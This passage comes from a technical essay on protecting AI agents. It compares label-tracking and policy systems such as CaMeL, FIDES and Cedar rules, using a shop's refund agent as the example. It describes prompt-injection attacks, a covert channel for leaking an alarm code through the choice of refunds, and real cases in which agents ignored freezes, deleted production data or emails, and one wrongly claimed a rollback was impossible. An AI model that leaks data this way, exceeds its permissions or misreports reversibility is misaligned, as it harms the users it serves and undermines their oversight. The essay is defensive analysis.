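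|---|---|
| Returns policy | Everyone |
| Kettle complaint | Rosa, the customer |
| Solicitor's message | Rosa, the solicitor |

An agent that has read the policy and the complaint may write to the customer, because she is permitted to read both. An agent that has read the solicitor's message may not write to the stranger. The layer can block that email without analysing its content. A breach would happen at a definite step, so the rule is a safety property.

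However, an agent that has read all three may write only to Rosa, so the layer blocks even the apology for the kettle. Nobody can reliably tell from the outside which parts of its input a language model used, so to be safe, everything it writes must carry the labels of everything it has read. *Sightline* (2026) calls the unnecessary labels that build up this way "label creep".

Labels can also record whether data are trustworthy. Data derived from several sources are trusted only if every source was. If refunds require trusted data, hidden text in a stranger's email can't trigger one, but neither can a genuine complaint from a stranger unless someone approves an exception.

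### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, reduces label creep by keeping outside data away from the model that makes the plan. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes how it divides the work between two models. The planning model writes a program that makes the tool calls, but never reads untrusted data directly. A quarantined model reads emails and web pages. It can return a value, such as an order number, but can't call tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks a label for each value and checks the labels before sensitive calls.

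If Rosa asks CaMeL to find the kettle complaint, refund the order and apologise, CaMeL writes a program containing those steps before any model reads the complaint. Hidden text in the complaint might corrupt the order number, but it can't add a step that mails the solicitor's message to a stranger. Because the plan can't depend on what the tools return, CaMeL is poorly suited to a request such as "deal with whatever is in my inbox".

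CaMeL assumes that the user, the planning model and the tools' code are trustworthy. It doesn't prove that its label tracking is sound, and calls formalising it a "crucial direction" for further work. Garby and colleagues found gaps in the tracking. A program can reveal a secret through the branch it doesn't take, and the loop that retries a failed program runs outside the tracking.

Garby and colleagues also reran CaMeL on the banking part of AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents everyday tasks and plants hostile instructions in the data they read. They compared it with their own agent, Randori, which also separates planning from untrusted data. Each agent attempted 16 tasks three times, for a total of 48 runs without attacks:

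| Tasks completed, out of 48 | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, label checks off | 32 | 34 |
| CaMeL, label checks on | 18 | 18 |
| Randori, label checks on | 36 | 31 |

The checks reduced the number of tasks CaMeL completed by almost half, but they blocked every attack in the runs that finished. There were only 16 different tasks, so the margins of error are around 20 percentage points or more, and small differences in the table mean little.

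Randori did better partly because its planning model can write exceptions into the program that allow certain untrusted data to be used for a sensitive action. The model must write these exceptions before it sees any outside data. When the researchers removed this option, Randori's score with MiMo-v2.5 fell from 31 to 26. With exceptions allowed, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. In both, the task was to make whatever payment a text file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

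Randori also has a stronger theoretical basis. Garby and colleagues proved in Lean that secrets can't influence what an outsider observes, for every program in their language, including those a model writes during the run. The proof covers the software that actually calls the model. It doesn't rule out a secret affecting whether a run finishes, which an outsider might notice.

Another approach is to check the agent's program before it runs. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) have the agent write in Haskell, a programming language whose type checker can reject programs that might break a policy. Garby and colleagues report that this system completed 15 of 21 messaging tasks without policies and 8 with them, while CaMeL completed 7 with them. Zhou and colleagues observed that many of the tasks require information flows that no secure policy would allow.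 A careful employer therefore wouldn't want an agent to complete some of the lost tasks unsupervised.

### FIDES

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planning model see some results and change its plan as it goes. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation has, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool, for example to forward three emails without reading them.

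If the model needs to know what a variable contains, it can open the variable, but the conversation then takes on the variable's label. The model can also ask a quarantined model a question about the contents. If the software restricts the answer to yes or no, the answer carries only one bit, and a policy may accept that much influence from untrusted data.

Costa and colleagues proved a property called explicit secrecy, under which a secret can't flow directly into data that an outsider can see. The property doesn't cover what an outsider infers from which tool calls the agent makes or when it makes them. The researchers considered a stronger guarantee too restrictive, because in practice it would forbid any publicly visible call after a call that might have read a secret. That restriction is close to the broad rule that would stop Rosa's agent from answering complaints.

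FIDES also assumes that the model is trustworthy, which the guarantee on calls did not require. In its successor, the agent may send a message if the recipients are permitted to read it or if the decision to send it was based only on trusted data. The second condition lets Rosa tell the agent to forward the solicitor's message to her accountant. But if the model were malicious or chose the wrong address, the same condition could allow it to disclose the secret.

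Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on all 97 AgentDojo tasks with GPT-4o, now an old model. Without label checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. With the checks, none did, once the researchers excluded cases that the benchmark had misjudged or that the policies allowed. The percentages of tasks completed without attacks were:

| Type of task | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
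|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Messaging | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Hiding data in variables recovered many of the tasks that plain label checks lost, except in travel, where the policies allowed most of the tools the agent needed anyway. The test somewhat favoured label checks because the researchers marked a kind of data as untrusted only if some attack in the benchmark used it. A real shop doesn't know where the next attack will appear, so it would probably have to mark more data as untrusted and accept that its agent would complete fewer tasks.

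*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) improved on these results with Prudentia, which tells the planning model about the labels and policies so that the model can avoid actions that would be refused. Using OpenAI's o3-mini and no human approvals, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks and FIDES completed 50.1%. Both label-checking systems completed more tasks without approval than an ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action, which completed only 24.3%.

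When people could approve exceptions, Prudentia with o4-mini completed 73.2% of the tasks with about 19 approvals in total, while FIDES completed 75.7% with about 37. Prudentia can ask a person to declare a piece of data trustworthy instead of asking about each action based on it, so a to-do list with ten items needs one approval instead of ten. It doesn't offer the same option for secrets, because whether someone should release a secret depends too much on the situation.

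### Flow admission in Agent libOS

Agent libOS checks information flow separately from permissions. Let x be the data that the agent wants to send, s the recipient, ℓ the label on the data and r the operation. Leaving out some bookkeeping, the runtime allows the transfer if

known(x, ℓ) ∧ (clear(s, ℓ) ∨ release(x, s)) ∧ integrity(ℓ) ≥ minimum(r).

The runtime must track where the data came from and which labels it carries. The recipient must have clearance for those labels, or a person must release this particular message. The data must also be trustworthy enough for the operation, even if a person releases the message.

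Unlike CaMeL and FIDES, Agent libOS doesn't need a trustworthy plan. The runtime keeps the list of recipients and their clearances, and the model can't add to it. By default, an unlisted recipient may receive only data of ordinary sensitivity. The company that runs the language model counts as a recipient too, so it needs clearance before the agent can read the solicitor's message. Labels stay on data when one agent passes it to another, so Rosa's agent can't use a helper agent to remove them.

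A release covers one exact message to one recipient and expires after a deadline. The original data keep their label, so if Rosa lets the agent send the solicitor's message to her accountant, the agent can't send it again. When a release is this narrow, a hijacked agent can do little with one careless approval.

Zhang doesn't prove that leaks are impossible, or claim to. Of the 42 runs with a real model, 12 tested complete workflows, and the agent completed the task and passed the safety checks in all 12. In one kind of task, it issued a refund through a browser while ignoring a planted instruction. But Zhang didn't test Agent libOS on AgentDojo, so its success rate isn't comparable with those of CaMeL and FIDES.

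### Missing and unnecessary labels

Label tracking can miss data that influenced an action and flag data that did not. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested FIDES on 40 cases in which data influenced an action indirectly, through the agent's choice of what to do. FIDES missed 23 of them, as expected of a system that tracks only direct flows. It also raised a false alarm in 94 of 140 cases in which the data had not influenced the action.

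A label also has to last as long as the data. FIDES erases its labels at the end of each run, according to *MemLineage* (2026). If the agent copied the solicitor's message into /support on Monday, Tuesday's run could read it as an ordinary file. Agent libOS avoids this by tying labels to stored versions of files and other objects.

Giving each customer's message to a new agent limits the damage hidden text can do and also reduces label creep. The agent that answers the kettle complaint never reads the solicitor's mail, so its apology doesn't carry that mail's label. This works well for separate requests, but not for a task that needs both messages.

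Another option is to estimate which inputs influenced each tool call and drop the labels of the rest. *Sightline* tested a method of this kind on AgentDojo and found that it removed more label creep than any of seven alternatives, the best of which removed 38.3%. The method kept the labels in almost all the attack cases, but a guarantee would require keeping them in every case.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, which uses ordinary software to intercept every attempt to write or share data. For difficult decisions, the software uses a second, isolated language model to check whether the proposed output reveals a protected record. In tests, between 0% and 3.3% of the protected items leaked, and the agent completed 72.4% of its normal tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative. These are good results, but difficult decisions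 about releasing data now depend on a model that can be wrong.

### Covert channels

Even if every message is labeled perfectly, an agent can communicate in other ways. Suppose Rosa's mailbox contains the shop's four-digit alarm code, and the stranger has placed 14 small orders in the north. The agent can choose which of the orders to refund. That gives it 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible combinations, more than the 10,000 possible codes, so the stranger can read the code from the list of refunds. The agent has permission for every refund and stays well within its quota of 40 a day.

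The layer could close this channel by treating a refund as a message to the customer who receives it. But it would then block refunds to anyone who isn't permitted to read everything the agent has read. The agent could also signal through timing, for example by answering a harmless email at an even or odd minute.

*Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* explains that a covert channel is typically a side effect of trusted software working as intended, so proving that the layer's code is correct doesn't remove these channels. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Lipner concluded in 1975 that Lampson's storage and legitimate channels could be closed with little overhead, but that closing the covert ones would slow a system down unreasonably.

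For customers who can accept a small leak, Lampson suggested an easier alternative: limit how much information the channel can carry. Rosa's shop could do this by sending replies in hourly batches and issuing refunds in a fixed order. At 14 bits a day, a 2,000-character message stored at 8 bits per character would take more than three years to leak. The alarm code would still leak in one day, and a single bit could reveal that the business is for sale. Limiting capacity therefore protects long documents much better than short secrets, which the agent should preferably never read.

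### Whether the layer is still thin

An exokernel checks ownership and permissions, but a layer that checks labels has to do more. It has to track where data came from, list what each recipient may receive, and control everything the model reads, because unlabelled text can leave freely. All of this adds to the trusted computing base.

Such a layer still counts as thin if it only carries labels forward and compares them. It isn't learned, and it can treat labels as opaque values, as AC4A does with the names of months. Planning around the labels can stay outside the layer, like a library operating system. In Prudentia, for example, Kolluri and colleagues improved the planning without changing the FIDES software that enforces the policies. FlowSeal isn't thin in this sense, because a learned model decides which messages reveal a secret.

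Somebody still has to choose the labels. A rule based on senders and recipients would protect the solicitor's message, but it would also stop the agent from giving the warehouse a customer's address for a replacement kettle. To allow that, the shop has to decide that an address may go to the warehouse but the rest of the complaint may not, and the layer can't infer that from the sender.

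## Rules that depend on what a resource means

A permission can also be too crude because it doesn't capture what a call means. Rosa's agent has permission to refund northern orders, but the permission doesn't specify an amount, so refunding $40 or $40,000 for the same kettle requires the same permission.

The exokernel's design created a similar problem. Engler wrote that when operating-system code moves out of the kernel and into libraries, the kernel loses the code that interprets what its resources mean, and so loses the ability to protect them. For example, it can't determine whose message has just arrived without network code, or whose file a disk block belongs to without a file system.

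Engler's group let applications supply the missing knowledge as small pieces of code, which the kernel tests and runs under restrictions. Putting the removed code back into the kernel would have defeated the purpose of the design, and nobody could anticipate every rule that future programs would need.

### Packet filters and disk blocks

An exokernel uses packet filters to determine which program each packet belongs to. Each filter is a list of comparisons, each requiring the bytes at a certain position in the packet to equal a certain value. The MIT group designed the filter language without loops or variables so that the kernel can easily detect when two filters overlap. The kernel can safely run a filter on every packet, including packets meant for other programs, because the filter cannot pass their contents to the program that supplied it.

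Disks were much harder, and the group needed three years and four designs to solve the problem. A table listing who may use each block would be too large for memory, and the kernel would need something very like a file system to manage it. But a correct library file system already keeps such a record in its metadata so that it can find its own files. The kernel could use that metadata if it could read and trust it. Earlier designs required libraries to describe their metadata in a fixed vocabulary, but Engler came to doubt that one could cover every useful file system.

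In the final design, called XN, each library supplies a function named owns, which takes a piece of metadata and returns the set of blocks it controls. Suppose a file's metadata m lists blocks 12 and 13, and the library wants to add block 47:

1. The library proposes new metadata, m′, and names block 47.
2. The kernel checks that block 47 is free and that the program has permission to change m.
3. The kernel runs owns on both versions.
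4. The kernel accepts the change only if owns(m′) = owns(m) ∪ {47}.

If m′ also claimed block 48, which holds another user's mail, the two sets would differ and the kernel would refuse.

This test would be worthless if owns could later return a different answer for the same metadata, for example by reading the clock. XN therefore requires owns to be an untrusted deterministic function, which always returns the same output for the same input. New metadata must own nothing, and the kernel tests every later change, so by induction the record stays correct. The kernel only has to prove that owns returns the right answer for the metadata in use, not for all possible metadata. Engler found that these checks added no measurable overhead to file system benchmarks.

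XN also runs a function called acl-uf, which checks a proposed metadata change and the requester's credentials, then approves or rejects the change. For example, it can reject any change that doesn't update a file's modification time.

The principle in each case is that the application makes the decision and the kernel checks the result with little computation. A library can choose block 47 using criteria that it never passes to the kernel. Engler admitted that his group kept slipping back into making such decisions in the kernel. He suggested that if a kernel designer is weighing many trade-offs, the decision probably belongs to the application. In Rosa's shop, the agent would decide whether to refund the kettle, and the layer would check the amount.

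### A limit on each refund

Brooker, in *Agent Safety is a Box*, gave an example of such a test in January 2026. He works on agent safety at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, and wrote his rule in Cedar, AWS's language for access rules. The rule permits a call to a refund tool if the caller's login has the username "refund-agent" and

context.input.amount < 500.

The last part refers to the amount the agent enters in the call. A gateway between the agent and its tools evaluates the rule and blocks any call that no rule permits.

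Adding a rule that depends on what a resource means doesn't weaken the guarantee on calls, because the layer then runs a call only if it is in P and satisfies the rule.

The earlier estimates of the shop's losses assumed that a refund never exceeds the price of the order and that the refund service never refunds an order twice. Suppose instead that the service pays whatever the agent enters, as often as the agent asks. The quota of 40 refunds a day then sets no limit on the money, because a single refund could be for a million dollars. With Brooker's rule, the most the agent can pay out in a day is

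40 × $499.99 = $19,999.60,

which is less than $20,000.

Brooker also mentions a stricter policy, under which a refund can't exceed the original purchase price and each order gets only one refund. In Rosa's region, the most expensive order cost $400 and the refundable orders add up to $80,000. Adding the rules one at a time gives these limits:

| Rule added | Most the agent can refund in a day | Most it can refund in total |
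|---|---|---|
| 40 refunds a day | No limit | No limit |
| Each refund under $500 | Less than $20,000 | No limit |
| No refund above the purchase price | $16,000 | No limit |
| One refund per order | $16,000 | $80,000 |

Without the last rule, the agent could refund the same $400 order 40 times a day, and the total would pass $80,000 on the sixth day. If refunds also go only to the card that paid for the order, the stranger can get back no more than he spent at the shop, although he might keep the goods.

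### Which facts the layer needs

The layer can check the $500 rule using only the call. The rule works even though the agent supplies the amount, because the service pays exactly the amount that the layer checked. If a hijacked agent enters $499, the shop loses that amount and no more.

Other arguments are claims about the world, and the agent can enter false ones. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* distinguishes facts in the login token, such as a customer's Platinum status, from facts in the model's own call. The model can't alter the token. But one of the article's rules, which forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, takes that date from the call. Unless the refund tool checks the date itself, a hijacked agent could get a refund on an order from last year by entering yesterday's date.

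The layer needs the price from the shop's order records to enforce the price rule, and the shop's refund history to enforce the limit of one refund per order.

Even the $500 rule depends on some knowledge of the tool. The layer only compares two numbers, so if the refund service takes amounts in cents, the limit is $5. The rule as Brooker printed it would also permit a refund of minus $1,000, and what that would do depends only on the refund service's code. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* states the requirement as "$500 or less" but gives a rule that refuses a refund of exactly $500.

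Cedar decides each request without regard to what happened before, so it can't use facts from earlier calls. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that AWS released an extension in 2026, Dogwood, that can. A Dogwood rule can require a value in the current call to match one that an earlier tool returned. In an example from AWS, the destination account must match an account number that a balance lookup returned within the past hour. Rosa's shop could similarly require the refund amount to equal the price returned by an order lookup. The agent would still copy the price from one tool to the other, but the layer would refuse the refund if the agent changed the price.

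The rule of one refund per order is harder to enforce this way. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that a rule can cover at most the past 24 hours of a single session, and that the caller supplies the session's identifier. The agent could therefore refund the same order again two days later.

The wording of such a rule also matters. The history includes the request the layer is deciding, so a rule that forbids a refund whenever the history contains a refund request for that order would refuse every refund. A rule that counts only completed refunds would allow two for the same order if the requests arrive together. The same problem arises with a quota that the layer doesn't reserve in advance. In an example from InfoQ, three $2,000 transfers get past a $5,000 cap this way.

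The shop would do better to mark the order itself, since the mark would last as long as the order and be the same in every session.

### Conditions in Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) also sets conditions on a call's arguments. Its rules can compare numbers, look for a value in a list or match a text pattern. When an agent calls a tool, Progent collects the rules for that tool and first tests those that forbid calls. If none applies, it looks for a rule that allows the call and blocks the call if there isn't one.

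In the main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks listed in an email. The agent opens the email and finds instructions to summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user's own account on Slack, a messaging service. Once the agent has looked up the account name, "alice", the rules allow Slack messages only to that account. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. The agent tries to comply, but Progent blocks the call because no rule allows the agent to send email.

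A Progent condition can refer only to the call's arguments and to fixed values, so it can't look up the price of an order. But somebody can write the price into the rule. While Rosa's agent handles the kettle complaint, its only refund rule could be

order = 4417 and amount ≤ 40.

This is much tighter than the $500 limit, and the layer doesn't need the order records when it runs the check. But the shop would need a new rule for each complaint. Shi and colleagues use a language model to write such rules.

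Their defence doesn't cover attacks that stay within the permissions the task needs. For example, an attacker could trick a shopping agent into choosing the attacker's product over other valid options. An attacker could likewise persuade Rosa's agent to refund an undamaged kettle at the correct price.

### Who should write the test

A refund rule differs from a packet filter in who can be trusted to write it. An application writes a filter to receive its own packets, and it loses messages if the filter is too narrow. The kernel only has to check that the filter doesn't take another application's packets. A refund rule has to restrain the agent, so the shop has to write it, because the shop owns the money and a hijacked agent would set the limit far too high.

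Engler described a closer match that his group didn't build. Both MIT exokernels let a program send network messages that falsely appeared to come from another program, because the group had designed them for insecure networks. On a trusted network, he suggested, a kernel could use "inverse" packet filters to reject outgoing messages that don't fit a set pattern. Because an inverse filter restricts the sender, someone else would have to write it.

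XN's acl-uf function is the best match among the parts the group actually built. The developer who defines a file type supplies the function, and XN runs it whenever a program tries to change the metadata of a file of that type. Nobody can change the function once it is installed. A shop is in much the same position as that developer when it defines a valid refund and applies the definition to every agent.

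If the shop buys its refund rules from a software vendor, the rules might contain a back door. Engler pointed out that a program can't easily check whether another developer's access function has one, such as a special user number that always gets access. His remedy was to make the function return the full set of permitted users, so that the kernel can test that set after every change. The shop would similarly want a description of every refund that the vendor's rules allow.

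### Low-level and narrow tools

How much the rules have to express depends on the tools. Suppose the shop could let its agent issue refunds in one of three ways:

| Tool | What the agent supplies | Where the knowledge of refunds sits |
|---|---|---|
| Shell, with permission to write the file of payments that the bank carries out each night | Any text | The agent's own scripts |
| Payment tool | A card number and an amount | Rules in the layer |
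| "Refund order" | An order number | The tool's code |

The shell is closest to an exokernel's interface. An agent with permission to write the payments file can write anything in it, just as a program with permission to write a disk block can change any of its bytes. The layer could still enforce a limit by copying XN. The shop would supply a function that lists the payments in the file, and the layer would run it before and after each change. The layer would accept the change only if the new list contained exactly one more payment, to a valid card and within the limit. This could work, but it is a complicated way to issue refunds.

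The payment tool gives the layer a clear amount to check. But Brooker's rule alone wouldn't stop the agent from entering the stranger's card number, so the shop would need another rule, and another piece of information, to tie each payment to a customer.

The "refund order" tool doesn't let the agent enter an amount or card number, so the agent can't falsify either. The tool reads the price from the order record, refunds the card used for the purchase and marks the order as refunded. The layer then needs only its original check that the agent may refund this order.

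The logic for handling refunds is now in the tool, so the tool's code becomes part of the trusted computing base. Brooker notes that a tool must not let an agent use it to cause unexpected side effects, which is the problem Hardy found in the compiler. He thinks cloud services already mostly prevent this, because their designers assume that clients are malicious. In its article on Cedar, AWS argues for putting rules outside the tools, because checks scattered across many tools are hard to audit.

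Both arguments have some force. A sensible design would enforce each rule where the facts it depends on are available. The refund tool has the prices and the list of refunded orders, so it should enforce the rules that use them. The layer can enforce limits that apply across several tools, such as a cap on the agent's total daily payouts.

This division is still compatible with an exokernel. Engler wrote that an exokernel may include high-level operations where protection requires them, and he accepted either one kernel or several trusted processes as the trusted code. When programs that distrust each other share something complicated, he recommended splitting the library into a mandatory part that protects the shared data and a part that any program can replace. The refund tool would be the mandatory part, and the agent would still decide which complaints to accept and how to apologise.

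Narrow tools bring back the problem that exokernels were meant to solve. If a kettle arrives without its lid and the shop owes the customer $6, "refund order" can only refund the full $40. The shop could add tools for partial refunds, exchanges and gift cards, but Engler's original complaint was that nobody can anticipate every need. Rosa can handle the unusual cases herself, as long as there aren't many.

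### How many rules can the layer hold?

Anderson required a reference monitor to be small enough for people to analyse completely. Each rule the shop adds gives them more to analyse, but it doesn't change the program that evaluates the rules, so someone could verify that program once. Speed is unlikely to be the limit either, since AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* reports that a typical decision takes under a millisecond.

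The program that evaluates the rules gets larger as the rules become more expressive. The MIT group's packet-filter engine had about 3,000 lines of code, roughly ten times as many as a fixed routine for sorting packets and about a third as many as the verified seL4 kernel. Code that checks a single fixed rule can be much smaller. The group's check that no two files in a directory have the same name took fewer than 100 lines.

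The rules also need checking. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on people writing correct and complete rules.

Software can find some mistakes in the rules. Cedar has no loops and no memory of earlier calls, so AWS's analysis tool can turn a set of Cedar rules into a mathematical formula and prove things about the rules. For example, it can detect a rule that never permits anything because it requires a customer to be both Gold and Platinum.

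AWS's system can also show how an edit changes what a rule permits. In one of AWS's examples, a discount rule excludes limited-edition products, and someone adds a condition so that the exclusion applies only to orders of more than 200 items. The edited rule permits a discount on an order of 73 limited-edition items, which the original refused, even though the added condition looks stricter. Progent can similarly prove that one set of rules allows nothing that another set would block. Neither system can detect that a shop wrote $500 in a rule when it meant $50.

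Rules about earlier calls are harder to verify. AWS's analysis doesn't work on Dogwood's history conditions. According to InfoQ, this is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. AWS also limits each installation to 25 of these rules, with at most three history operators in each.

AWS's tutorial *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) shows how useful the missing analysis would be. It gives seven sample controls for an agent that trades shares. One is meant to stop the agent from trading after 15 minutes without contact from a human adviser, but the rule as printed permits trades only if there has been no contact in the past 15 minutes.

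The samples also combine badly. The tutorial writes each limit as a separate permit, but Cedar allows a call if any one permit matches and no rule forbids it. If someone installed the samples together, an agent that had just looked up a share price could trade past the $60,000 limit, because the rule about fresh prices would permit the trade.

Even a correct set of rules adds to the trusted computing base through the facts it uses:

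| Refund rule | Facts it needs | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| Under $500 | The amount | The call itself |
| No more than the purchase price | The price paid | Order records |
| One refund per order | Earlier refunds | Order records |
| Within 90 days | The order date and today's date | Order records and a clock |
| Only if the kettle arrived cracked | The kettle's condition | No reliable record |

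Anyone who can change these records can change what the rules allow. If the shop kept its list of past refunds in /support, where the agent can write, the agent could delete an entry and refund the order again. A few rules that rely on one well-protected order database are therefore easier to trust than a single rule that relies on five systems.

XN could leave decisions to untrusted code because the kernel could independently test each result by checking that the set of blocks had grown by exactly the block the library had asked for. The layer can test the amount of a refund in a similar way, but it has no such test for whether the customer is telling the truth about the kettle's condition. If a customer with an undamaged kettle lies and the agent believes him, his $40 refund satisfies every other rule in the table.

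## Harm to the person the agent acts for

If the agent refunds an undamaged kettle, the shop loses $40 through a permission the shop itself gave the agent. An exokernel isn't designed to prevent this kind of loss. It protects each program's files from other programs, but it doesn't stop a program from scrambling its own.

An agent owns almost nothing itself. Rosa's agent works on her mailbox and on the shop's folder and money, using permissions that she and the shop lent it. If it overwrites the returns policy with nonsense, the shop loses the policy. The layer protects the payroll clerk from Rosa's agent quite well, but it protects Rosa only where her agent has fewer permissions than she does.

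### How far Rosa should trust her agent

Engler distinguished three levels of trust between programs that share resources:

- Mutual trust. Any two UNIX programs that the same user runs can change each other's memory, so they may as well trust each other not to be malicious. They still need protection from each other's mistakes.
- One-way trust. A network server with wide permissions starts a copy of itself for each user, and the copy gives up its extra permissions before it acts for that user. The copy trusts the server, but the server doesn't trust the copy.
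- Mutual distrust. Two unrelated programs exchange messages, and neither relies on the other.

Trust between Rosa and her agent should be one-way, with the agent relying on her but not the reverse. Running the agent under her own account, with all her permissions, makes the trust mutual by default, which is a bad assumption for software that reads strangers' mail. Mutual distrust doesn't fit either, because an agent that doesn't accept Rosa's instructions is no use to her.

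Engler used fork, the UNIX operation that starts a new process as a copy of an existing one, to explain what one-way trust requires. To save time, the parent and child share pages of memory. When either one writes to a shared page, it gets its own copy. A parent that doesn't trust its child must keep sole control of the shared pages, so that the child can damage only copies. Rosa could similarly keep control of the originals and let her agent change copies.

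Xok, the later of the two MIT exokernels, also guarded against accidental errors. A program had to specify a capability in every system call. If a buggy child process accidentally tried to write to its parent's memory, it would probably supply the wrong capability, and the kernel would refuse the call.

### Three deletions

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. A freeze on all changes was supposed to be in force, and the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval. The freeze must have been only an instruction, because the agent could still change the database.

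The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data anyway. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that included database changes. An agent's claim about whether its action is reversible therefore needs to be checked against another source.

In April 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* is a first-hand account by the company's founder, Crane. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging, a separate environment for testing. It ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It used an API token, a key that programs use instead of a password, which it had found in an unrelated file. Crane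 had created the token to manage web domains. The deletion took one call and nine seconds. The agent's rules forbade destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them.

When Crane wrote his account, no one knew whether the data could be recovered, and he believed he had lost three months of it, along with the newer backups. Railway later recovered the database, according to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company's account of the incident. Crane says Railway's tokens couldn't be limited at all, while Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed but that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Most of the narrower tokens he describes are limited by where they work, such as in one project or environment, rather than by which operations they permit. A token limited to staging would have protected the database, but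 one created to manage domains in production might not have.

The third case, from February 2026, involved Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta. She asked an OpenClaw agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". According to her explanation, quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. But her real inbox was so large that the software had to compact the conversation (shorten it to fit what the model can read at once), and her instruction was lost. She couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on. Windows Central reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete.

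No attacker took part in any of these cases, and that seems to be common. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 130 of them the model did something its user didn't intend, and in 56 it failed to follow an explicit instruction. In 28 reports the instruction had dropped out of the conversation, as Yue's did. Prompt injection played a part in only 21. People may notice a deleted folder more readily than a stolen password, so the reports probably understate attacks. Even so, defenses against hijacking alone would miss most of the failures in this collection.

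### A separate identity

In all three incidents the agent could do far more than its task required, and a simple lookup would have refused the deletion:

| Incident | What the task needed | What the agent could also do | Check that would have refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Work on the version in development | Change the production database | A login for the development database only |
| PocketOS | Work in staging | Delete production volumes | A token for staging only |
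| Yue's inbox | Read mail | Delete mail | Permission to read but not delete |

These checks don't depend on whether the model retains an instruction. Replit added the check in the first row after the incident, by automatically separating development databases from production ones.

Such checks work only if the agent has its own login. Rosa must be able to delete her own mail, so an agent that uses her login can delete it too. With a separate login, she could also cancel the agent's access from her phone without locking herself out.

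A separate identity does little to limit an agent that can also use another one. Railway's API checked the PocketOS agent's request and allowed it because the token was valid. Abdelwahab recommends a newer way for agents to connect to Railway, which leaves no token on the user's disk. The user picks which projects the agent may reach, and the agent's tokens expire quickly.

Even narrow permissions expose whatever the agent needs access to for its job. Rosa's agent has to write in /support, so it can overwrite the returns policy stored there, whichever login it uses.

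### Adding without deleting

Sharma and Grossman give an example of an agent misreading a harmless request. A user asks it to find room on the calendar for a meeting, and it deletes existing events to make room. In the calendar they describe for AC4A, "write" covers changing and deleting events, while "create" covers only adding them.

Suppose Rosa grants her agent "read" and "create" for June, and asks it to fit in a meeting on a day that is already full:

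| What the agent tries | Operation needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| List the day's events | read | Allowed |
| Delete the 2 p.m. event | write | Refused |
| Move the 2 p.m. event to 4 p.m. | write | Refused |
| Add the meeting at 2 p.m., on top of the existing event | create | Allowed |
| Add 300 invented events | create | Allowed |

The grant prevents the deletion if the calendar's permission function classes deletions as writes. The sample function described earlier would not do so for a call named delete_event. Even if the deletion is blocked, Rosa may end up double-booked, and the agent can't move the 2 p.m. event, as she would have done herself.

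But the remaining mistakes are easier to repair. Rosa can undo an unwanted addition by removing it, since the old events are still in place, whereas to undo a deletion she needs a copy from somewhere else.

The application has to distinguish adding data from changing or deleting it. Sharma and Grossman mention that a file system might define only "read" and "write", with "write" covering creation, changes and deletion. Rosa's shop has the same problem, since adding a line to the log and erasing the returns policy both need permission to write in /support. The shop could grant "read" on the policy and a new operation, "append", on the log. This kind of grant doesn't help with tasks that consist of deleting things, such as clearing out an inbox.

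### Working on copies

An agent can safely have permission to delete if it deletes from a copy. Zhong and colleagues built a file system on this principle, called YoloFS, which sits between the agent and the real files. If Rosa's agent worked on /support through it, this would happen:

1. The agent opens the returns policy to change it. YoloFS copies the file to a separate store and sends the agent's changes to the copy.
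2. The agent deletes the log. YoloFS marks the log as absent in the agent's view and leaves the real file alone.
3. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed. The agent can return to any earlier snapshot.
4. At the end, Rosa sees the net changes and either commits them to the real files or discards them. The agent can't commit its own changes.

The YoloFS evaluation used 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage, such as a formatting tool that deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, the coding agent Claude Code stopped to ask the user in one task and let the damage happen in the other ten. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, it mistook the damage for part of the job. For example, one script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, which the agent considered normal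 for a deployment.

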